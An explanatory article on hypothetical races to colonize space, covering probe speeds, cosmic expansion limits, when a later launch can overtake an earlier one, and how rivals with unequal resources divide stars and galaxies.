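# Races to colonize space: launch timing, overtaking, and the burning of the cosmic commons

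## What is a race to colonize space, and why would arriving first matter?

A race to colonize space is a contest in which rival groups send spacecraft to stars and galaxies that nobody owns, and each star or galaxy goes to whoever lands there first. The rivals might be countries, companies, factions within one civilization, or separate species. Nobody can run such a race today, but economists, philosophers and physicists study it because known physics does not seem to forbid it and the result might last for billions of years. The economist Robin Hanson published an early model of it in 1998, and most later work responds to that model or builds on it.

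### Probes and the speed of light

The colonizing craft is a probe, an uncrewed machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses the material there to build copies of itself and launchers for them. Engineers often call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-reproducing machines. A group's targets are the star systems or galaxies it aims for. A hop is one flight from launch to landing, and each hop adds one generation of probes. The frontier is the outermost region that probes have reached at a given time.

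No engineer has built a machine of this kind, but living things come close. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. They assumed a copying machine of 30 grams, including its computer and manipulator arms. Their cautious upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying craft that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. Freitas's craft would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

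A probe cannot travel faster than light, and getting close to the speed of light, c, takes a lot of energy. Bringing a probe of mass m to speed v takes (γ − 1)mc² of energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the Lorentz factor, which grows as v approaches c. At 0.9c, γ is about 2.3, so the launch takes about 1.3 times the energy that converting the probe's entire mass would yield. At 0.99c, γ is about 7.1, and at 0.999c it is about 22. Launching at 0.999c instead of 0.99c therefore takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than one percent. A lone traveller would have little reason to do this, but in a race to a galaxy a million light years away, it would give a lead of about 9,000 years over a rival travelling at 0.99c.

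### How much remains in reach

Cosmic expansion sets a second limit. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up. The space ahead of a probe keeps expanding as it travels, so a probe sent to a galaxy that is far enough away will never arrive.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the present boundary of the reachable universe (Ord's own term is "affectable") at 16.5 billion light years from Earth. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe. Roughly three more galaxies move permanently out of reach every year.

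Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. The loss becomes serious only after something like a billion years, when it reaches 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain reachable. Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of a successful launch, by even one part in 5 billion.

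A civilization has reason to hurry into space only if it has rivals. The expansion of the universe does not create a race by itself, since a civilization without competitors or internal conflict could prepare for a million years and lose almost nothing.

Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant strength. That assumption is now in some doubt. In 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, combined its distances with other measurements and found signs that dark energy changes over time, at a significance of more than three standard deviations, according to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025). In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, finds the result convincing, while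 George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks the team has misinterpreted its data. The final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

There is a permanent limit on which galaxies can be reached only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) also notes. If dark energy weakened but the acceleration continued, Ord expects roughly the same picture, with a finite number of galaxies in reach. If the acceleration stopped, the limit would disappear, and reachable galaxies would no longer be slowly lost each year. Rivals could still compete for the nearer galaxies.

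### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg tried to show that a civilization confined to one solar system could start claiming billions of galaxies. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when intelligent life has had so long to spread. If crossing between galaxies is easy, aliens could already have come from millions of places, which makes their absence harder to explain.

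Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins by collecting energy with a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. They proposed to build it from the planet Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining equipment, which throws rock into space, where factories turn it into thin mirrors. The mirrors beam power back to the mine, which then digs faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is usable, and that it takes five years to turn mined rock into a working collector in orbit. Each round of mirrors provides the power to build a larger one, so growth is exponential. Under these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years,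 with most of the material removed in the last four.

The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic coilguns, so a probe need not carry fuel to accelerate. It does need fuel to stop, and this almost entirely determines its size. Braking a 30-gram self-replicating machine from half the speed of light with a fission rocket takes a craft of about 35 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three kinds of rocket, as well as a probe with no rocket that is slowed only by cosmic expansion and so suits only the most distant galaxies. The launch times assume that the whole swarm is used only to power launches.

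| Braking method | Launch mass (30 g copier) | Speed | Galaxies targeted | Launch time (30 g copier) | Launch time (500 t copier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 t | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 t | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

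These totals include spares because a collision with a speck of dust can destroy a probe at such speeds. The plan sends two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 0.99c. The 4.1 billion galaxies are far fewer than Ord's 20 billion, mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and assumed that probes would coast and lose speed as space expands.

Each probe that arrives repeats the process on a smaller scale, building a swarm around a star in its new galaxy and then sending probes to all the other stars there at nearly the same time. Two or three generations of probes are enough to reach almost every star. In Hanson's model, colonists instead move outward in many short hops, and the number of hops considerably affects what kind of colonist ends up at the frontier.

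This plan is speculative. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest points. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they supposed, getting beyond the Local Group would become a problem. The rest of the argument has more margin for error. Even the 500-tonne machine, nearly 17 million times heavier than the one they favoured, would need only thousands of years of launching, far less time than the flights would take. Ord calculates that light itself would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. The big decisions would be made in a brief period at the beginning and would keep producing results for tens of billions of years.

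### The rule that makes it a race

Armstrong and Sandberg did not try to make the expansion they described as fast as possible. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, later asked what changes when two groups want the same galaxies. The whole subject depends on the rule that an unclaimed target goes to the first arrival, and no authority can enforce a different rule at a distance.

It is an assumption that the first to arrive keeps its claim. Sandberg defends it by arguing that an owner could destroy the resources rather than surrender them. The assumption that no authority could intervene has a firmer basis, because police cannot travel faster than light either. Suppose a government discovers, a year too late, that some faction has launched a probe at 0.99c. A radio order to turn back would need 99 years to catch up with the probe, and the probe might ignore it. At 0.999c the order would need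 999 years. Ord shows that nothing sent more than 8.2 billion light years away could ever come back or get a message home, even at the speed of light. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. People on Earth could never learn what probes did in the other 18 billion galaxies within reach, or punish it. Sandberg concludes that rules have to be in place before the groups lose contact, since nobody can impose them later.

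One ambitious group is enough to start a race. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest several that might want to colonize space: people who hope to fill the universe with good lives, space enthusiasts, some religious movements, and fugitives from a dominant power. A dominant power that wanted to stop them could not easily chase every probe, so it would do best to arrive everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. This is preemption, acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. It means that groups with no other interest in space might still join the race. The argument depends on how plausible the threat is, and a group that sees no plausible rival has no reason to preempt.

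Economists call a resource that anyone can use a commons. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the idea famous with the example of a shared pasture, where each herdsman gains by adding another animal, so the herds grow until they ruin the grass. The unclaimed matter and energy of space are a cosmic commons in the same sense.

The Alaskan halibut fishery is a closer earthly parallel, because there the damage came from the speed of the harvest. Managers had capped the total catch, but any boat could compete for a share of it, so owners put money into catching fish faster, even though extra boats did not increase the total. By the 1980s the fleet had far more boats and gear than the catch required, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. Managers responded by repeatedly shortening the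 season, until boats landed the whole commercial catch, about 43 million pounds, in a few days a year. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described a year's fishing squeezed into two 24-hour openings. Crews went out in dangerous weather because staying in port meant losing their share, according to PBS, the American public broadcaster.

The race ended in 1995, when managers gave each qualifying skipper a fixed share of the catch that nobody else could take. A skipper with a guaranteed share can wait for good weather. But the quotas worked because a government could keep everyone else off the fishing grounds, and no government could do that in another galaxy.

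### What the rivals stand to win or lose

A race for the cosmic commons would determine who gets the targets, what the owners use them for, and how many resources everyone uses to get them. These outcomes can vary independently, and people who worry about such a race often have only one of them in mind.

An online essay, *If the stars were given out today*, divides the stars of the reachable universe in proportion to present wealth. Each dollar would bring its owner about 4.4 million stars. Millionaires, who are 1.5% of the people counted, would receive nearly half, but people with less than $10,000 would still get on average as many stars as there are in 3% of the Milky Way. The division would hardly matter to anyone with ordinary wants, but it would matter enormously to a group that could always use more resources to pursue its aims, such as one that wants as many happy people as possible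 to exist. Some writers on AI therefore worry about who will own the stars, and ask whether a short lead in AI could decide it.

How colonizers use what they claim also matters, because a fair division among many owners could still turn out badly. One group might fill its galaxies with worthwhile lives, while another might use every star it takes to launch more probes. Hanson worries that a fast-moving frontier favours the second group.

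Racing also burns the commons, which means that rivals use resources to get ahead when all of them would prefer to have kept those resources for later. If two equally matched rivals both launch at 0.999c instead of 0.99c, each uses three and a half times as much energy, but they divide the same galaxies in the same way.

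## Can a later launch overtake an earlier one?

Two rivals will hardly ever launch on the same day, and the group that launches first does not always arrive first. Suppose one group sends a probe to a target at distance L, travelling at speed v₁. A second group sends its own probe d years later at a higher speed, v₂. The first flight takes L/v₁ and the second takes L/v₂, so the second probe lands first if d + L/v₂ is less than L/v₁. That is the same as

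d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

The right-hand side grows in proportion to the distance, while the delay stays fixed. A faster second probe therefore draws level at a distance of d/(1/v₁ − 1/v₂), and the second group wins the race to every target beyond it. Suppose the first probe travels at 0.99c and the second at 0.999c. If the second leaves a year later, it draws level after about 110 light years. If it leaves a century later, it draws level after about 11,000 light years, well inside the Milky Way. Even after a delay of 10,000 years, it catches up at about 1.1 million light years, less than halfway to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The first group gets only the targets closer than that, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, the second group gets nearly everything.

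### The catch-up window

The catch-up window is the longest delay after which a faster probe can still arrive before a slower one launched earlier. No probe can travel faster than light, so for a target at distance L the window is at most L/v₁ − L/c, where v₁ is the first probe's speed. When v₁ is close to c, this limit is about L/(2γ²c), where γ is the first probe's Lorentz factor, because 1 − v₁/c is then about 1/(2γ²). Doubling γ therefore cuts the limit to about a quarter.

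The table gives the maximum window for four speeds of the first probe. It ignores the expansion of the universe, which matters only in the last column.

| Speed of first probe | Proxima Centauri (4.2 light years) | Across the Milky Way (100,000 light years) | Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 1 billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4 years | 100,000 years | 2.5 million years | 1 billion years |
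| 0.8c | 1 year | 25,000 years | 625,000 years | 250 million years |
| 0.99c | 15 days | 1,000 years | 25,000 years | 10 million years |
| 0.995c (γ = 10) | 8 days | 500 years | 13,000 years | 5 million years |

A leader travelling close to the speed of light is practically safe from being overtaken over short interstellar distances. To beat a 0.99c probe to Proxima Centauri, a rival would have to launch within about two weeks of it. Over a billion light years, a faster rival could launch up to 10 million years later, far longer than the human species has existed, and still arrive first.

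The rival does not need to be much faster, either. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed difference of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. One billionth of the speed of light is 30 centimetres per second, slower than walking pace. At lower speeds the same difference makes up for a longer wait, because the time it saves is proportional to 1/v². Two probes launched together at about half the speed of light, with speeds differing by 30 centimetres per second, would arrive four years apart.

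The leader can shrink the window by flying faster. At γ = 1,000, a rival would have to launch within 500 years of the leader to overtake it within a billion light years. The window closes completely if the leader already travels at the highest speed that any technology allows, since a later rival could not exceed that speed. Sandberg expects collisions with dust to limit probes' speed, although a heavier and better shielded probe could go faster. The leader can also send a second, faster wave that overtakes its own earlier probes, so a rival has to beat whichever of the leader's probes would reach each target first.

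### Ships that are obsolete before they arrive

Science fiction writers described later ships overtaking earlier ones long before anyone modelled a race for galaxies. In Don Wilcox's "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years" (1940), a ship reaches its planet after nearly 600 years and finds it already settled by people who left later in faster ships. A. E. van Vogt's "Far Centaurus" (1944) has the same premise, with a 500-year trip to Alpha Centauri.

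People who wanted to plan real missions took it more seriously, because it seemed to be a reason never to launch. Marc Millis of the Tau Zero Foundation, which promotes interstellar flight, named it the incessant obsolescence postulate. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, states that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will reach the destination sooner and with more modern equipment. The novelist David Brin has called the same problem "Zeno's paradox in reverse".

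Andrew Kennedy showed that the worry eventually expires. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls the problem an incentive trap and the way out of it the wait calculation. Suppose the trip would take τ₀ years with today's engines, and that the top speed of spacecraft doubles every h years. A crew that waits t years before leaving arrives after

t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/h)

years. Each extra year of waiting costs a year. It also shortens the trip, by a fraction (ln 2)/h of whatever the trip would then take. The gain and the cost balance when the trip takes h/ln 2 years, which is about 1.44 doubling times. As long as the trip would take longer than that, the crew does better to wait. Once it takes less, every further year of waiting delays the arrival. In this simple version the distance to the star affects how long the crew should wait, but not how long the best trip lasts.

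Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light years away. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe as it crossed Pluto's orbit, would take 12,000 years to get there. According to a passage from Kennedy's paper quoted on the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams, if the speed doubles every century, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. That wait is slightly longer than the best one. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the optimum, which is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. That crew arrives after 780 years, ten years ahead of the crew that waited 690 years and more than 11,000 years ahead of one that left at once.

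Whether a later launch can overtake an earlier one depends on how quickly attainable speed doubles, which nobody knows. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) fits a curve to 211 years of speed records, from an 1804 steam locomotive that moved at about walking pace to Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres per second. The curve rises by 4.72% a year and doubles every 15 years. At that rate, a mission would not arrive sooner by waiting once the trip takes about 22 years or less. Millis looked at the energy a mission needs and found that world energy production grew by 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. Speed grows only as the square root of energy, at least well below the speed of light, so Millis's figure raises that threshold to about 107 years. Energy growth one standard deviation above the average would lower it to 56 years, and growth one standard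 deviation below would raise it to about 1,250.

Heller's curve looks like the weaker guide. It joins locomotives, aircraft and rockets into a single trend, and Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically change the predictions. The growth in speed has also stalled, since no spacecraft leaving the solar system has been faster than Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977. If the growth rate were zero, the incentive trap would disappear, because no later ship would be faster than one that leaves today.

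The more durable part of Heller's work deals with high speeds. A probe's speed cannot keep doubling as it nears the speed of light, so Heller let its energy grow exponentially instead and recalculated the best launch date. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, there is no point in waiting once probes can reach 19.6% of the speed of light. That is close to the 20% that the Breakthrough Starshot project proposed for its laser-driven sails. It makes sense to wait longer for farther stars. If probes start at 20% and keep improving on the historical trend, the best launch speed is 36% of the speed of light for Sirius and 57% for 70 Ophiuchi, which is 16.6 light years away. For stars beyond that, it approaches the speed of light.

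Planners could reasonably dismiss the risk of being overtaken on trips to the nearest stars, but it is a serious concern for trips to other galaxies, where almost any future improvement is worth waiting for. In a comment at Centauri Dreams, Kennedy wrote that calculating when to leave may be crucial when groups compete to colonize a particular world, since a group that leaves at the wrong time ends up last. Each group also has to guess when its rivals will leave. Millis points out that being overtaken matters only to people who want to arrive first. Someone who wants to leave Earth as early as possible, or to keep a colony alive wherever it ends up, can ignore it.

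### What cosmic expansion changes

The catch-up condition assumes that space is static, which is accurate inside a galaxy and close enough for targets within a few hundred million light years. On longer flights, the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, even without drag. The farther the probe travels, the faster the galaxies it passes are receding from its starting point. Its momentum relative to those galaxies falls in inverse proportion to the scale of the universe.

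Fast probes lose less of their speed in this way than slow ones. In about 11 billion years, distances between groups of galaxies will have doubled. A probe launched today at 0.5c will by then be moving past nearby galaxies at 0.28c, while one launched at 0.99c will be moving past them at 0.96c. A fast probe can therefore launch even later than the table suggests and still overtake a slow one.

The leader can recover the lost speed by stopping. Its probe lands, builds a launcher from local material and sends a copy onward at the original speed. Sandberg reports Stuart Armstrong's calculations of the benefit, which use a realistic history of cosmic expansion. A probe launched once at 0.5c can get about 4 billion light years from home. With a stop every billion years it gets 86% farther, and with endlessly frequent stops 90% farther. At 0.8c the gains are 60% and 61%. Stopping once every billion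 years therefore gives nearly all of the benefit. Going 86% farther means reaching more than six times the volume, and so more than six times as many galaxies. Probes very close to the speed of light gain much less because they lose so little speed.

These stops need few resources and little time. Only one probe has to leave again, plus enough spares to cover the expected losses on the next leg. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that newly arrived machines would need about 40 years to put a star system's resources to use. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could make up those 40 years over the next billion light years by going 12 metres per second faster. Finding somewhere to stop may be harder. The great voids between clusters of galaxies are some 300 million light years across, although they contain scattered galaxies that a probe could use.

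Cosmic expansion also lets a leader become uncatchable by settling beyond the edge of its rival's reachable universe. Sandberg notes that even the slower group can do this if its head start in time or distance is large enough.

A slower leader needs a very long head start to reach any galaxies that a faster rival cannot. The edge of the reachable universe is 16.5 billion light years away in today's distances, and it comes about one light year closer with each year that a launch waits. A leader that travels at 0.99c and refuels often can get to 99% of that distance. If its rival can travel at practically the speed of light, the leader needs a head start of about 165 million years before its farthest galaxies start to lie outside the rival's reach. A leader at 0.8c against a rival at 0.99c needs more than three billion years. A short lead secures galaxies this way only when the two are equally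 fast, and then it secures about three for each year.

A head start in distance is easier to get, because rivals can gain one by spreading out in different directions. Suppose two groups leave Earth in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. When each has gone 5.5 billion light years in today's distances, a third of the way to the edge of the reachable universe, they are 11 billion light years apart. Nothing launched at that moment could ever travel farther than that, so from then on neither frontier can catch the other, whatever engines either side invents.

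Some groups may want only to escape, not to win galaxies. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider fugitives from law enforcement and small groups that a powerful one wants to control. They argue that a weaker group would likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. They expect both to be fairly easy for any space-faring group of reasonable size.

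Simple flight looks less secure under the catch-up condition. A pursuer at 0.99c catches a fugitive that left a century earlier at 0.9c after only 990 light years. To stay ahead, the fugitive has to match the pursuer's speed or hide its direction. Hiding its direction doesn't help if the powerful group has already expanded everywhere, a preemptive move that Armstrong and colleagues also describe.

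### Overtaking inside the target galaxy

So far, a single landing has counted as claiming a whole galaxy. A galaxy like the Milky Way is 100,000 light years across, though, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the flights from the first landing site to the other stars take tens of thousands of years. That delay is trivial next to a journey of a billion years, and Armstrong and Sandberg could neglect it because they weren't considering rivals. But if two groups from the same civilization launch only centuries apart, the delay could determine which group gets most of the stars.

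One proposal for exploiting the delay is a probe that gathers material in flight, copies itself and spreads out sideways, so that by the time it arrives, copies are heading for every part of the galaxy. Suppose such a probe sets out 10,000 years after an ordinary one, and both travel at 0.99c. In the 10,000 years before the copies arrive, the ordinary probe's descendants can spread no more than about 10,000 light years from their landing site. If the galaxy's disc faces the incoming copies, they reach all of it at nearly the same moment. The first group then holds about 4% of the disc and the later group takes the rest.

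That is the most favourable case for the newcomers. If they approach the disc edge-on, they have to cross it from the near side to the far side, and the first group's probes, spreading from a landing site on the near edge, can stay ahead of them much of the way. With the same delay, the first group would then keep about 70% of the disc. Galaxies lie at every angle, so the advantage would vary a great deal between targets.

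The first group can also defend its lead easily by aiming separate probes at a few dozen well-spaced stars in the galaxy instead of landing in one place. No part of the disc would then be more than about 10,000 light years from a landing site, so a lead of 10,000 years would be enough to hold nearly all of it. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan already sends forty probes to each galaxy at 0.99c, but the extra probes are there to allow for losses to dust, so the first group would need more than forty.

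Copying in flight is also very hard, because the probe would have to build the copies from intergalactic gas that hits it at nearly the speed of light. To avoid slowing down, it would have to throw most of the gas it catches out behind it. By conservation of energy and momentum, a probe at 0.99c could keep at most 71 grams of every kilogram it collects, even if it could turn the rest into a perfectly aimed beam of light. At 0.999c it could keep 22 grams. Ordinary matter is also scarce, averaging about a quarter of a proton per cubic metre, so a collector of 1,000 square metres would sweep up roughly 4 kilograms over a billion light years and could keep less than 300 grams at 0.99c. A magnetic scoop thousands of times larger might gather enough to build with, but nobody knows whether one could work at such speeds.

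The idea's defenders have a partial reply. They argue that the probe need not scoop up gas, because it can stop occasionally to build what it needs and still average more than 0.9c. They add that a probe carrying a working society could do research on the way. If its inhabitants learned mid-journey to go from 0.99c to 0.999c, they would overtake dormant probes that had left before them. They would also stay ahead of any 0.999c probe that left home later, since they would already have covered part of the distance.

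At that point the proposal is a version of the refuelling stop. A probe that stops at a galaxy along the route can build any number of copies there and send each one to a different part of the next galaxy. This needs no new physics, but the stopping places must be close to the straight line, because a small detour can cancel a small speed advantage. A probe at 0.999c is less than 1% faster than one at 0.99c, so if its route zigzags between stops at more than about 8 degrees from the direct course, the slower probe flying straight arrives first.

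## Does the side with more resources always win?

A group that wants to overtake its rival needs faster probes, which require more mass and energy. If two groups start from the same place at the same time with the same technology, they differ only in how much mass each controls. Sandberg modelled that race, and in the simplest case the group with more mass gets everything. The weaker group has some ways to avoid this, but most of them depend on secrecy, luck or a mistake by its rival.

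### How mass becomes speed

Suppose a group controls a total mass R. It builds probes from a fraction f of that mass and turns the rest into launch energy. Sandberg assumes perfect conversion, so a mass M yields the full Mc² of energy. The probes together have mass fR, and getting them up to speed takes (γ − 1)fRc². The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Setting these equal and cancelling Rc² gives

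(γ − 1)f = 1 − f, and so γ = 1/f.

A group that builds probes from a fraction f of its mass can launch them at a Lorentz factor of γ = 1/f, which corresponds to a speed of v = c√(1 − f²). If it builds them from half its mass, they travel at γ = 2, or 0.87c. If it builds them from only a tenth, it gets a fifth as many probes, and they travel at 0.995c.

If the group builds N probes of mass m each, then f = Nm/R, so γ = R/(Nm). This is the mass the group can devote to each probe, divided by the probe's own mass. A group with twice the mass can send the same probes with twice the Lorentz factor.

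Carrying fuel for braking increases the resources each launch needs. Even with an ideal engine that turns all its fuel into a beam of light, the launch mass must be at least γ(1 + v/c) times the mass of the machine that lands. This ratio is 3.7 at γ = 2, 5.8 at γ = 3 and 19.9 at γ = 10. At high speeds the total resources needed per landed machine therefore grow roughly as 2γ², so doubling γ takes about four times the resources.

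### The richer group copies its rival

Suppose one group has more mass than the other. The richer group can send the same number of probes, of the same mass, to the same targets, and use all its leftover mass for extra launch energy. Its probes travel faster, so they reach every target first.

The lead gained from having more resources can be small. If the weaker group launches at γ = 2 and its rival has 1% more mass, the rival launches at γ = 2.02, ignoring braking fuel. The rival then travels at 0.869c instead of 0.866c, which puts it about 3,800 years ahead after a million light years.

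Having to carry fuel for braking reduces the speed advantage of the side with more energy but does not eliminate it. With the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, four times the launch energy per probe raises the speed only from 0.80c to 0.83c. Over a million light years, the faster probe still lands 50,000 years earlier.

The richer group has to know where the weaker group's probes are going, but it can learn this by watching them leave, then send faster probes while it can still overtake them. In the example with a 1% advantage, it could wait more than 3,000 years to launch them.

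### Secret targets

The weaker group can win some targets by sending fewer, faster probes. Suppose its rival has four times its resources and spreads them evenly over all the targets. If the weaker group concentrates on slightly less than a quarter of the targets, it can put more mass behind each probe than its rival does and win all of those. A rival that knew which targets these were could move resources to them and win them instead. Sandberg notes that it would then have to leave some other targets for later. Nobody else is heading for those, so the richer group would still get them.

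The weaker group therefore has to keep its list secret and choose it at random, because a rival can work out a predictable list. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel published the first version in 1921.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) analyzes a version in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. A weaker side with budget X, facing a rival with budget Y, can expect to win X/(2Y) of the total value. The formula is also a good approximation for strict budgets when there are ten or more contests. A group with a quarter of its rival's resources can expect an eighth of the targets, but it would get none if its rival knew its plans.

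People seem able to find this strategy. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had 128 students at Purdue University play in pairs. One player divided 200 tokens among eight boxes, and the other divided 120. When the higher bid always won the box, the weaker player should in theory have skipped each box with 40% probability and bid a random amount of up to 50 tokens on the others, while the stronger player bid a random amount on every box. The weaker player should then have won 30% of the boxes, and the students in that role won 29%. Under the same strategy, a group with a quarter of its rival's resources would ignore three quarters of the targets and win about half of the rest.

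If one side must commit publicly, the other can tailor its reply. Under Paarporn and Marden's formulas for this case, the weaker side gets nothing if it commits first, which agrees with Sandberg. If the richer side commits first, the weaker side gets X/Y of the targets, or a quarter in this example. The richer side therefore has a reason to keep its plans secret, or to hold back a reserve until its rival has launched.

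The weaker group has to keep its secret for the whole catch-up window, which is about three months for a probe travelling at 0.995c to a star 50 light years away and about 13,000 years for the same probe travelling to Andromeda. Secrecy is therefore much more useful for nearby stars than for other galaxies.

A single launch might be easy to hide. A 5-kilogram probe at 0.99c carries as much energy as about 650 million tonnes of TNT, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launcher wastes an equal amount. But a complete Dyson swarm would supply the total in less than a ten-millionth of a second, so one launch would barely show in the swarm's energy use. Hiding millions of launches, or the launchers themselves, would be harder.

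### Probes as lottery tickets

Extra resources no longer increase a probe's speed once it reaches a limit. One cause of such a limit that Sandberg examines is collision with dust, which destroys a probe if the impact energy exceeds the energy holding the probe together. For a probe as strong as diamond that must survive a 2.5-microgram grain, the limit is a Lorentz factor of about γ = 2.5 if the probe weighs 5 kilograms and γ = 30 if it weighs 100 kilograms. A richer group can therefore raise this limit by building heavier probes.

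Heat is harder to avoid, because the thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. A cube one metre across would reach 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron, at γ = 12. A rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre would not get that hot until γ = 96.

When both groups are at the speed limit, chance decides who lands first. Over a billion light years, a speed difference of 0.3 millimetres per second changes the arrival time by about nine hours, so tiny launch errors would make the order of arrival random. Dust adds to the uncertainty because it can destroy probes. By Armstrong and Sandberg's worst-case estimate, only about one probe in 31 would survive the trip to the most distant galaxies at 0.99c. At that rate, a richer group that sent forty probes would have a 27% chance of losing them all, while a rival that sent ten would have a 28%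 chance of getting at least one through.

Sandberg therefore compares probes to lottery tickets. If all the probes are alike and each is equally likely to land first, the first group's chance of winning is its share of the probes, R₁/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two groups' resources. This assumes that both groups spread their probes over the same targets and launch them equally accurately. Sandberg gives the chance as R₁/R₂, which cannot be right as it stands, because two equally rich groups would both be certain to win and the richer of two unequal groups would have a probability above one.

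The weaker side does better in a lottery. Its best strategy is to spread its resources evenly, and it no longer needs to keep its plan secret. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a version in which each token gave an equal chance of winning the box. The weaker player should have won 37.5% of the boxes, and students in that role won 36%.

| Situation | Weaker side's share if it has r times its rival's resources | Share if r = 1/4 |
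|---|---|---|
| Richer side sees the weaker side's plan and replies | 0 | 0 |
| Neither side sees the other's plan | r/2 | 12.5% |
| Both sides are at the speed limit | r/(1 + r) | 20% |
| Weaker side sees the richer side's plan and replies | r | 25% |

Sandberg points out that the richer group can still use its surplus to secure some targets and leave its rival to compete for the riskier ones. The weaker group might then launch probes that will probably fail, because a small chance of winning a target is better than no chance.

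### Gathering nearby resources first

The weaker group can also try to become the richer one before the main race begins. Sandberg's example is a race to targets 200 light years away, in which the first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and the second has 20%. Each wants to send probes with a combined mass equal to that of a whole solar system. He ignores the resources needed to build the probes and counts only the launch energy, so that γ = 1 + R/(Nm). The first group's probes then leave at γ = 1.8, or 0.83c, and arrive after a little over 240 years. The second group's leave at γ = 1.2, or 0.55c, and take 361 years.

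Suppose the second group doesn't launch at the distant targets at once, but sends probes at 0.55c to the stars around it. After t years it controls everything within 0.55t light years. With 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources in each cubic light year, it has gained

R(t) = 0.004 × (4π/3) × (0.55t)³ ≈ 0.0028t³ solar systems.

It then uses all of this to launch at the distant targets, with γ = 1 + 0.0028t³. Its total time is the t years of gathering plus the flight time.

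| Years of gathering | Solar systems gained | Speed of final launch | Arrival (years after the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67c | 302 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.86c | 239 |
| 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.988c | 215 |
| 20 | 23 | 0.999c | 220 |
| 40 | 181 | almost c | 240 |
| 50 | 354 | almost c | 250 |

The poorer group does best to gather resources for about 12.5 years, which takes it about seven light years from home. Its probes then arrive just under 215 years after the start (Sandberg gives 214), about 26 years ahead of the richer group's. If it gathers for less than seven years, it has too little energy to catch up. If it gathers for more than about 40, it is too late at any speed, because light needs 200 years for the trip and the richer group needs about 240.

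Two of the example's simplifications matter a great deal at this distance. It leaves out the 40-year delay before machines can use the resources they claim on arrival, which would erase the second group's entire margin, though Sandberg acknowledges the omission in a footnote. It also assumes probes that weigh more than either group's total resources. If the groups had to supply the probes' mass from their own resources, and the weaker one could still manage only 0.55c, the richer one would travel at 0.98c and arrive in about 205 years, too soon for the weaker one to beat it by gathering more resources.

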